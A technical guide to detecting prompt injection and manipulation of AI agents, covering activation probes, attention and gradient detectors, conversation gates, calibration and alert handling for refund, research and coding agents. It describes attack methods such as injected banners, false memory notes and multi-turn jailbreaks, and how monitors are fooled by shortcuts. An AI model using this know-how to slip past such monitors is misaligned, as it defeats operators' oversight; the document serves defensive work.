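It may take dozens of counterfactual re-runs to show that a remark changed what an agent does. An activation probe can use activations the model already computes as it processes the conversation, so it could raise an alert before the agent acts.

### Turning activations into a score

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token by a list of numbers, called an activation, which reflects the token and the text before it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers for each activation. Probes often use the last token's activation because it reflects the whole text.

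The simplest probe starts with two sets of examples, such as manipulated and legitimate conversations, and averages the activations in each set. If the averages are *μ*ₘ for manipulated and *μ*ₗ for legitimate conversations, the difference gives a direction:

*v* = *μ*ₘ − *μ*ₗ.

To score a new activation *h*, the probe measures how far along this direction it lies from the midpoint *c* between the two averages:

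*s*(*h*) = (*h* − *c*) · *v* / |*v*|.

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and |*v*| is the length of *v*. A positive score means *h* is closer to the manipulated average.

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the manipulated conversations are at (4, 6) and (6, 6), with an average of (5, 6). The legitimate ones are at (1, 3) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 2). The direction from the legitimate average to the manipulated one is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the midpoint between the averages is (3.5, 4). A new conversation at (4, 5) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 1), so it scores (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 1.1, and a probe with a threshold of zero flags it.

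The same probe can also learn to detect a conversation's topic instead of manipulation. Suppose the first number mostly reflects how much a conversation is about money, and the manipulated training examples are all about refunds. An honest refund request at (7, 2) has the same second number as the average legitimate conversation, but it scores 0.5, so the probe flags it too. Many probes use logistic regression, which learns a separate weight for each number, but they would make the same mistake if the topic of money helped separate the training examples.

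### Before and after reading a document

An early method compared the model's activations at two points in the same task. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, recorded the last token's activation after the user's request, and again after the model had also read an outside document. They trained a classifier on the difference:

Δ = *h*(request and document) − *h*(request).

The idea is that a document containing a new instruction changes the model's apparent task, an effect called task drift, while an ordinary document does not. Classifiers that read the activations of six models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on a test that included kinds of attack absent from training.

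The classifiers responded to more than the topic. In one test, each attack told the model to answer a question, while the matching clean text included the same question and answered it. On Phi-3 3.8B, a probe on the later layers separated attacks from clean texts with an AUROC of about 0.99, but a probe on the first layer reached only 0.62. On a more varied private dataset, a probe scored 0.934 without retraining, slightly below a commercial text classifier that scored 0.959 and whose training data resembled the test data.

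Like the defences that re-run the agent, this method relies on the user's request being trustworthy, so it is a poor fit for the shop. It is also designed to detect a new task, but a false claim about an exception leaves the task unchanged. An operator could compare activations before and after the claim, but a true claim would change them too. The method also does not measure whether injected text affected the model's behaviour, since Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar distances whether or not the model had carried out the injected task.

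### Changes in character

Priming might change an agent's manner without changing its task, for example by making it more eager to please. Persona vectors are meant to measure such changes. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes how to build one. Researchers instruct a model to show a trait in one set of replies and its opposite in another, using five versions of each instruction. They average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other. Projecting the activations from later replies onto the vector gives a score for the trait at every turn.

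Sycophancy is an obvious trait to track in the refund conversation, but it can be hard to measure. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) built vectors for six traits, and the sycophancy and toxicity vectors performed poorly in validation at first. The model under study had refused too many prompts, and the model judging its replies had misclassified some of the others. Collecting more replies and using a stronger judge solved both problems.

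*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far a model moves from its default assistant persona during simulated conversations. Models stayed within the assistant range in conversations about coding or writing, and moved furthest from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy, although nobody was trying to jailbreak them. Earlier text can therefore shift activations without any attack, and a monitor that raised an alert whenever the persona drifted would flag many people who were honestly discussing their feelings. The refund conversation, which is about one order throughout, might cause much less drift.

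### Putting instructions into words

A reviewer cannot tell from a score what the model is trying to do. In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) trained an interpreter that converts activations into a list of instructions. The software records one middle layer's activations for the last 128 tokens of a reply. A learned conversion turns them into input for an adapted version of the same model, which writes the list.

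The interpreter first learns to reproduce correct lists. Reinforcement learning then rewards it according to

coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty,

where coverage is the share of the real instructions that appear in the list, and hallucination is the share of listed items that nothing in the conversation supports. Missed instructions cost more because a reviewer can spot an invented item but not one that is missing.

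| System | Injected instructions recovered | Hidden objectives recovered |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 67.6% | 84.4% |
| Activation Oracles, an earlier interpreter | 46.0% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5.5, reading only the reply | 53.6% | 55.6% |

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less impressive than it looks, because a text monitor in a real deployment could also read the prompt, where the injected instruction is written out. PRISM would be most useful for detecting objectives that aren't written down anywhere, but its labels come from prompts that include the objective.

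An operator could pause each tool call and check the list of recovered instructions for any that no principal authorised. In the refund case, the list might include "honour the approved exception" whether or not the exception was real. An instruction can also appear in the list without the model having acted on it. On one jailbreak benchmark, the model complied with none of 1,500 harmful prompts, but PRISM recovered 61.5% of the adversarial instructions. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record what the prompt asked for, not what the model followed.

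### Attacks that succeed and attacks that fail

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested whether a model's internal signals track the presence of an attack or its effect. They adapted five methods to two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, and gave each model 2,000 prompts with injections and 1,000 harmless ones in the same format. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma.

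- PIShield is a linear classifier on the last token's activation, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
- The J-lens converts activations into words the model may be about to use, and a probe looks for concepts related to attacks.
- Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves from the trusted task to the outside text. Attention is the weighting that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step.
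- The Role Confusion method measures how closely the model's representation of outside text resembles that of a system message.
- The exposure probe, from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, predicts whether an agent's latest tool result contained an injection.

The table gives the AUROC for successful and failed attacks, each compared with the same harmless prompts.

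| Method | Qwen: successful | Qwen: failed | Gemma: successful | Gemma: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks, while the other three were better at detecting successful ones. An operator who looked only at overall AUROC on Gemma would choose PIShield (0.935) over Attention Tracker (0.707), even though Attention Tracker was better at detecting the attacks that did harm.

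Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise and reject a blatant injection, whereas a subtle one leaves less trace but has more influence. Differences in wording could also produce this pattern. To get enough successful attacks, the researchers replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions that ended in a sentence giving the injection authority. These versions make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a method that reacted to that sentence would appear to detect success. They make up only 7% on Qwen, which shows the same pattern, so they cannot explain all of it.

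Gupta and Tembey cite an analysis by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which the exposure probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of those turns, the agent explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

### Training a probe on the effect

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained separate probes for presence and effect. Both use attention. For each attention head, one of the many units that calculate these weights, the software computes

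*ρ* = *I* / (*I* + *D*),

where *I* is the attention on the developer's instructions and *D* is the attention on the untrusted data. One probe uses these ratios to predict whether an injection is present, and the other to predict whether the model will follow it. The system refuses a request only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

The presence probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on this test, but refusing every injection it found would also have blocked every task the model would have completed correctly. The table shows how the combined system handled 500 attacks on Qwen3-8B, which had to classify the sentiment of a text under six versions of its instructions. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

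| Instructions | Failed attacks | Refused unnecessarily | Successful attacks | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 322 | 12.4% | 178 | 4.5% |
| L1 | 235 | 8.9% | 265 | 7.2% |
| L2 | 457 | 9.2% | 43 | 21% |
| L3 | 450 | 6.2% | 50 | 12% |
| L4 | 500 | 0.2% | 0 | – |
| L5 | 500 | 0% | 0 | – |

Qin and colleagues report missed attacks as a share of all 500 attacks, and that share never exceeds 3.8%. As a share of the attacks that would have succeeded, missed attacks reach 21% at L2, where few attacks worked. The higher figure is more relevant to an operator whose agent is already fairly robust.

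In the shop's case, the customer's messages would be the untrusted data, and the agent has to attend to them to do its job. High attention to the claimed exception would show at most that the agent is using it.

### From synthetic chats to real ones

Gradients are another internal signal. They show how a model's parameters would have to change to make a given output more likely. The GradSafe detector calculates the gradient for making the model begin its reply to a prompt with "Sure", then measures how closely this gradient's direction matches that of the average gradient for known unsafe prompts.

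Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, applied GradSafe to multi-turn jailbreaks. They scored user messages individually, in overlapping groups of three, or all together, and used the highest score in the conversation. The table gives the AUROC.

| Model, attacks and harmless chats | Single messages | Groups of three | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
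| Llama 3.1 8B, human-written attacks, synthetic chats | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, human-written attacks, real chats | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, automated gradual attacks, real chats | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, human-written attacks, real chats | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The result depended heavily on the choice of harmless conversations. With groups of three messages, a threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real chats contained jailbreak attempts, so not all of those alerts were mistakes, but the detector would still have been unusable. The synthetic chats were shorter, which probably made them easier to separate from the attacks.

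The detector usually ranked a successful automated attack below an ordinary chat. These attacks begin with neutral questions and let the model supply the harmful content, but the detector reads only the user's messages. Length may also have contributed. The attacks had a median of three user turns, while many of the ordinary chats were longer and so had more chances to produce one high score.

The refund conversation would probably be even harder to detect, because it contains no unsafe request. Adding more of the conversation does not reliably help, since it lowered the AUROC on Llama and raised it only slightly on Qwen.

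### What a near-perfect score can hide

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, show how a probe can score almost perfectly without detecting malicious content. They placed a banner with a malicious instruction on screenshots from a web-browsing task and trained a probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to separate these from clean screenshots. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.998. They then changed the banner's content and scored the new screenshots with the same probe.

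| Banner | Compared with clean pages | Malicious banner compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe did not distinguish the malicious banner from gibberish, so it had mostly learned to detect a banner with text on it. The 0.718 score is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but it is based on only five harmless instructions and 20 test cases.

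The researchers found a different shortcut when the injection was in the page's text or in a tool result. The probe's AUROC was 0.705 and 0.771, but a classifier using only four numbers reached 1.0. One of those numbers was the prompt's added length relative to its clean version, which was zero for every clean example and positive for every attack. A deployed detector has no clean version to compare with, so this classifier is useful only for exposing a flawed test. When they compared the attacks with harmless insertions of roughly equal length, the probe usually scored the harmless text higher.

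A probe can also learn which dataset an example came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Testing on held-out examples from the same datasets overstated AUROC by 8.4 percentage points compared with testing on a dataset left entirely out of training.

An operator testing a probe for priming should therefore include true claims with the same wording and length as the false ones.

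### What a probe could add for priming

If an honest and a dishonest customer write the same words in the same context, a probe on the model's activations cannot show who is lying, and neither can a text detector. The activations depend on the model's parameters and context, so they are the same for both customers, apart from tiny numerical differences. If the agent has also read a record that contradicts the customer's claim, the activations might reflect the conflict, but software could check the record directly.

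None of the detector experiments described here tests priming that contains no instruction. The closest example, from Gupta and Tembey, is a support conversation in which a client claims to be an administrator, but it includes explicit demands. *The Assistant Axis* shows activations shifting without an attack, but it measures the model's persona, not whether someone has manipulated an agent into an action.

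A probe might still help estimate whether a claim is influencing the agent. An operator could re-run many past conversations with and without the suspect claims, label each by how much the payment rate changed, and train a probe to predict that label from one reading of the activations. The re-runs would then be needed only for training. A high score would be a reason to look up the claim before paying. The idea is untested, and the probe would need the same controls as any other.

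A shop that rents a closed model would depend on the provider to run a probe, but a detector that uses logs, such as the one by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, works with any agent whose tool calls the shop records. The methods also differ in how much computation they add. BASIS needs two short calculations once the attention weights are available, GradSafe needs a gradient for every user message, and PRISM has to generate a whole list.

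A probe's weights also apply only to the model whose activations it was trained on. Sheta and colleagues rebuilt the GradSafe reference for Qwen and still got results close to chance, so repeating the procedure on a new model may not be enough. The shop would need to keep its labelled conversations, run them through each new model, retrain the probe and test it on real customer chats before using it to hold payments.

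## Choosing, calibrating and combining detectors

An operator deciding whether to check an agent's inputs or its outputs would want both checks tested on the same conversations. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026) ran such a test in *HRGuard*, on 1,000 five-turn conversations about personal relationships. Half of the simulated users want help manipulating someone, for example getting money from a lonely person they met online. The other half suspect that someone is manipulating them and want advice.

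### A gate before the reply and a gate after it

The earlier gate reads all the user's messages so far, before the model replies. The later gate reads the model's reply and the conversation before it. In both gates, a language model labels signs of manipulation, and software converts the labels into a risk score and a running total that decays. If the score or the total is too high, or a severe label appears, the gate sends a fixed refusal instead of the model's reply and ends the conversation.

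Each conversation has a direct version and a reworded version that hints at the same aim. The table gives the share of would-be manipulators who got harmful help. Without a gate, that share was between 71% and 89%.

| Model | Earlier gate: direct | Earlier gate: reworded | Later gate: direct | Later gate: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 11.6% | 0% | 0% |
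| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0% | 6.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Rewording weakened the earlier gate on all four models and had almost no effect on the later one. A likely reason is that the earlier gate has to infer the user's aim from the wording, while the later gate can read the model's written plan.

Tan and colleagues also report rates for all users combined. Under the earlier gate, these rose from 0.0% to 4.6% on Llama and 5.8% on Qwen. They are harder to interpret because they include the people seeking advice, whom the gates ignored in this test. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the combined rate was 5.8% even with direct wording, when no manipulator got help, so the harmful replies must all have gone to people seeking advice.

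Either gate can also fail almost completely. On Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier gate lowered the manipulators' success rate only from 74.0% to 72.6%. On Qwen2.5 14B, the later gate left the rate at about 80%. Tan and colleagues did not establish why. With both gates in place, no manipulator got harmful help in 4,000 conversations across eight models, which is a good reason to combine them.

However, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the gates' labels and judged the final conversations, so it could have missed the same harm twice. Two other judges also found less harm with the gates, though one found harm in only 9% of ungated conversations, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 41%. A third additional judge, Llama 3.2 3B, rated the gated conversations as more harmful than the ungated ones.

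The main test also doesn't measure how often the gates block honest users, because the software knew who was seeking advice and let them bypass the gates. When the software didn't have that information, the later gate blocked 7.6% of advice seekers on Llama 3.2 3B and 5.2% on DeepSeek V4 Pro. The benchmark contains no ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show how often the gates would interrupt other users.

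These results only partly apply to an agent that is itself the target of priming. In HRGuard, the user openly wants help against a third person, and the harm is visible in the reply. The refund agent's reply to a dishonest customer could be identical to its reply to an honest one, so a later gate for that agent would have to compare the proposed payment with the shop's records. The gate can still act in time, since software can hold a proposed payment just as it can hold a reply, and the amount and order number don't depend on how the customer worded the request.

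### One manipulated session in a thousand

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 sessions, of which 100 contain manipulation. A detector that catches 90% of those and flags 11.6% of legitimate sessions will raise 90 correct alerts and about 11,600 false ones. If each alert takes two minutes to review, staff will spend about 390 hours finding those 90 sessions.

The operator could run a second check on the flagged sessions and keep only those it also flags. Assume the second check catches 80% of manipulated sessions and flags 2% of legitimate ones.

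| Alerts after | Manipulated sessions | Legitimate sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 90 | 11,588 | 0.8% |
| Second check, independent errors | 72 | 232 | 24% |
| Second check, correlated false alarms | 72 | 1,159 | 6% |

If the detectors' errors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by that detector's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. The odds start at 1 to 999. The first detector multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.116, or about 7.8, and the second by 0.80 / 0.02, or 40. A session flagged by both therefore has odds of about 0.31 to 1, which is a 24% probability of manipulation. Review time falls to about ten hours, but the operator misses 28 manipulated sessions instead of 10.

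The last row assumes that the second check still flags 2% of all legitimate sessions, but 10% of those the first detector flagged. This could easily happen if both detectors react to any mention of an exception. The second check then removes far fewer false alerts.

Correlated misses matter more if the operator raises an alert when either check flags a session. Independent checks would then catch 98 of the 100 manipulated sessions. If the second check missed every session that the first missed, they would catch only 90.

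There is some evidence that different detectors make the same mistakes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on tool-call traces. Three that used different features of the traces all flagged legitimate traces more often when they resembled attacks. One flagged 38.7% of these lookalikes and 11.8% of ordinary legitimate traces. That detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but its precision would be only 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacked, and 0.4% if one in a thousand were.

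*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors and found a shared weakness that is closer to priming. One category included answers that a misleading cue had changed, and the benchmark kept only cases in which the monitored model answered correctly without the cue and wrongly with it. The monitors tended to miss these cases while raising few false alarms. A vote among several such monitors would probably not help much. A better second check uses different evidence, such as a record that the customer can't write to.

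An operator can also improve precision by checking only sessions that reach an important action. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions lead to a proposed late refund, including 80 of the manipulated ones. The first detector alone would then raise 72 correct alerts and 223 false ones, which is again a precision of 24%. It would not check the other 20 manipulated sessions, but those don't lead to a refund. However, honest customers asking for late refunds probably look more suspicious than others. If the detector flagged 38.7% of these honest customers, precision would fall to about 9%.

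### What each approach offers

| | Message filter | Conversation detector | Record check | Action monitor | Counterfactual re-run | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | One text | The turns so far | A claim and the operator's records | Tool calls and results | Behaviour with and without a passage | The model's internal numbers |
| When it can act | Before the agent reads the text | Before each reply | Before the action | Before a call, if software holds it | Usually after an incident | Before the action |
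| What it misses | Plausible false claims | False claims in ordinary conversations | Claims that no record covers | Bad choices within permitted calls | Influence from passages left in place | Manipulation unlike its training examples |
| What it wrongly flags | Documents that contain instructions | Long or sensitive conversations | True claims that nobody recorded | Unusual but authorised work | True claims that rightly changed the action | Harmless text that resembles its training attacks |
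| Cost | Usually under a second | A model run per turn | A lookup, plus upkeep of the records | Low for rules, a model call per step for a judge | Often dozens of runs | Little computation, but retraining for each model |
| Access needed | Incoming text | Conversation history | Records the sender can't change | A gateway between agent and tools | A copy of the agent and simulated tools | The model's internals |
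| Privacy burden | Low if it stores nothing | High, because it keeps conversations | Low, limited to the relevant record | Medium, because logs contain personal details | High, because it keeps the full context | Medium, because the numbers come from private text |

The evidence for these approaches is uneven. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with weaknesses in how agents process input, such as prompt injection, and only 4.7% with weaknesses in their actions, such as tool misuse.

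### A refund assistant

The shop should start with the record check, because a false claim about an exception matters only if the agent can pay a refund because of it. Software outside the agent should hold every late refund until it finds a matching exception or an authorised person approves the payment. If the customer's program sends the conversation history, the server should also compare the agent's supposed replies with its own log. A conversation detector can help staff decide which held refunds to look at first, but its precision is too low for it to reject refunds by itself.

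The assistant may also read text written by outsiders, such as product names from marketplace sellers. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen message filters on this kind of text by replaying 675 customer-service tasks. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 67% of the harmless tool results and would have stopped 80% of the tasks. The two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged none of these results.

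Liu then hid attacks in product names and set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless results. The Prompt Guard 2 models caught 58% and 61% of the attacks. A newer Horizon-Labs filter, trained on examples that resembled agents' inputs, caught all of them.

The shop shouldn't choose a filter by its detection rate on another benchmark. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the filter PIGuard caught 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 2% on another. False-positive rates were more consistent between the two sets of agent tasks, so a filter that constantly interrupts one agent will probably do the same to another. The shop can easily measure each candidate's false-positive rate by running it on the shop's own tool results.

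### A web-research agent

A research agent usually works for the person giving it instructions, so defences that trust the user's request suit it better than they suit the shop. The main risks are that a web page will redirect the agent, get it to leak information or skew its report.

The operator can limit leaks by restricting the agent to reading and writing its report, and by checking any outgoing information, as Safe Url does. A message filter can screen pages before the agent reads them. A second model can detect redirection by comparing the agent's actions with the user's request.

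One such monitor, AlignmentCheck, receives the request and the tool calls but not the text of the pages, so that text can't influence it directly. Abbasi and colleagues tested it on recorded runs from AgentDojo. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones. Its precision would be 32% if 2% of runs were hijacked, but only about 2% if 0.1% were.

The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on other traces did no better than chance on AgentDojo. These included a reconstruction of DriftNet's design, which had an AUROC of 0.998 on the benchmark it was trained on and 0.481 on AgentDojo. An operator should therefore be wary of buying a trained trace detector based on its published score.

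An agent can produce a skewed report without taking any forbidden action. To make this less likely, the operator can require two unrelated sources for each important claim and show the user which claims have only one. For reports that will inform a major decision, the operator can also rerun the agent without a suspect page and see whether the conclusion changes, but doing this for every report would take too much compute.

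### A coding agent with stored memory

Code repositories are full of legitimate instructions, which makes message filters less useful. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a layered defence that needlessly scrutinised or filtered 5.7% of legitimate retrieved texts, mostly because they contained instruction-like language, as technical documentation typically does. Also checking the agent's response let the defence recover from some overly strict filtering.

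If an agent has stored memory, a false note such as "the security team has approved this package" can also affect its work weeks later. The operator can trace such notes with the same list of claims and sources that the refund agent needs.

Memory can legitimately influence an action, so that influence alone doesn't justify an alert. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports that, across 13 models, a detector based on the origin of stored memories flagged about 41% of sessions in which the memory held only legitimate facts, such as meeting times. The earlier version of the study measured false alarms on sessions that contained attacks but ended safely, so it did not show how the detector would treat ordinary use.

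Coding agents also get new tools frequently. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools from one trained detector, its false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. The detector had learned which tools were normal and could not reliably judge the rest.

For this agent, limiting what commands can do is a better foundation than trying to recognise bad intentions. The operator can run the agent in an isolated copy of the project, keep passwords out of reach, and require approval before the agent publishes a package, deploys code or deletes data. These limits still apply if the agent acts on a false note or uses an untested tool. They don't catch a subtle security flaw in code the agent is allowed to write, so that code still needs testing and review.

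### Setting the threshold

The operator should choose the threshold using legitimate sessions from the agent itself, then measure the false-positive rate on a different set. A small calibration set can be misleading. *PVDetector* (2026), for example, calibrated thresholds on 100 harmless queries so that a detector flagged at most 1% of them. If the threshold is as low as this limit allows, the detector will on average flag about 2% of new harmless queries, and there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the true rate exceeds 3%.

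Testing a detector for rare manipulation requires a much larger set of legitimate sessions. Suppose one session in a thousand is manipulated and the detector catches 80% of those. For half of its alerts to be correct, it can flag only about 0.08% of legitimate sessions. To be 95% confident of meeting that target, the operator would have to test about 3,700 new legitimate sessions with no false alerts. An operator who can't collect that many should assume most alerts will be false and choose mild responses.

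### An acceptance test

Before relying on a detector, the operator should test it on complete sessions, because false alarms add up over a session. In Liu's test on AgentDojo, an older ProtectAI filter flagged only 3.5% of harmless tool results, but 12.4% of tasks had at least one flagged result. The manipulated and legitimate sessions used for testing should match in length and topic, and some pairs should differ only in whether a claim made in the session is true.

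The legitimate sessions should include the conversations most likely to be wrongly flagged, such as a nurse asking about overdoses or a branch manager who has an approved exception. The operator should report the false-positive rate for these separately. If they make up 2% of the legitimate sessions, the detector could flag every one and still have an overall false-positive rate close to 2%.

To test a detector on unfamiliar manipulation, the operator can leave one kind out of the training data, test on it, and repeat this for every kind. When Mishra and colleagues did this with five kinds of attack, the variant of their network trained to ignore attack type had an average AUROC of only 0.647. Similarly, a small language model that Yang and colleagues trained to recognise insecure code missed none of the insecure code in their test, but missed 86% of cases in which a model had exploited a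 loophole in a coding task.

The test should also measure when alerts arrive. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) marked the first harmful step in traces from coding agents and counted a detection as timely if the alert came at that step or up to three steps later. A set of 847 pattern-matching rules flagged 86% of harmful traces, but more than three-quarters of their alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% of the detections were timely, about what random timing would achieve, so the rules gave a timely alert in about 20% of harmful traces.

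For the refund agent, an alert three steps after the payment is too late. An alert before the payment can be useful if it identifies the unsupported claim and doesn't just react to harmless text. A suitable measure is therefore the share of unauthorised refunds for which such an alert arrives before the payment. Some detectors can't alert in time in a short conversation. Mishra and colleagues' signal for softening refusals needs at least as many turns as its window, normally six, but the dishonest customer asks for the refund on turn five.

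Finally, the testers should let attackers who know how the detector works revise their attacks, since results on fixed attacks usually overstate how well the detector protects the agent. The operator should repeat the whole test after changing the agent's model, tools or memory system.

### Responding to an alert

The response to an alert should depend on how likely the alert is to be correct and how much harm the action could do. Under the earlier assumptions, an alert from the first detector has a 0.8% chance of being correct. If the agent is about to pay €480, the expected loss is about €4. After the second, independent check, the chance is 24% and the expected loss about €114. A quick lookup is worthwhile in either case, but fifteen minutes of a manager's time may be worthwhile only in the second.

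When the only evidence is suspicious wording, the agent should seek confirmation from a record or person that the customer doesn't control. It can continue with harmless parts of the task in the meantime. Mishra and colleagues suggest other mild responses, such as warning the user or writing an entry in an audit log. Ending the conversation, as HRGuard does, is too severe for weak evidence, because a single false alarm could deny help to someone who wants advice about a controlling partner.

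If two independent checks point to manipulation, software can remove the tool that could do the damage. The refund agent could still find orders and answer questions, but would have to place payments in a queue for approval. A research agent that had read a suspicious page could keep reading but could not send messages.

A clean restart makes sense when there is good evidence that something false has entered the context, such as a forged reply or a claim that the records contradict. The software starts a new session with the customer's request and facts from the shop's records, leaving out the disputed claim and everything the agent wrote based on it. It also has to block any stored notes that came from the claim, or the agent will load the claim again. The restart doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, so the operator has to look for those separately.

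A person should make the decision when the action is hard to reverse and the records are inconclusive. The reviewer needs to see the exact payment and the missing record, not just a risk score. Mishra and colleagues propose a similar explanation that identifies the main warning signs and summarises the relevant parts of the conversation, but leaves out thresholds that would help an attacker.

The operator can add the reviewer's decisions to the test set, which will probably contain few real cases. Reviewing only alerts would leave out every manipulation the detector missed, so staff should also check a random sample of the important actions that raised no alert.
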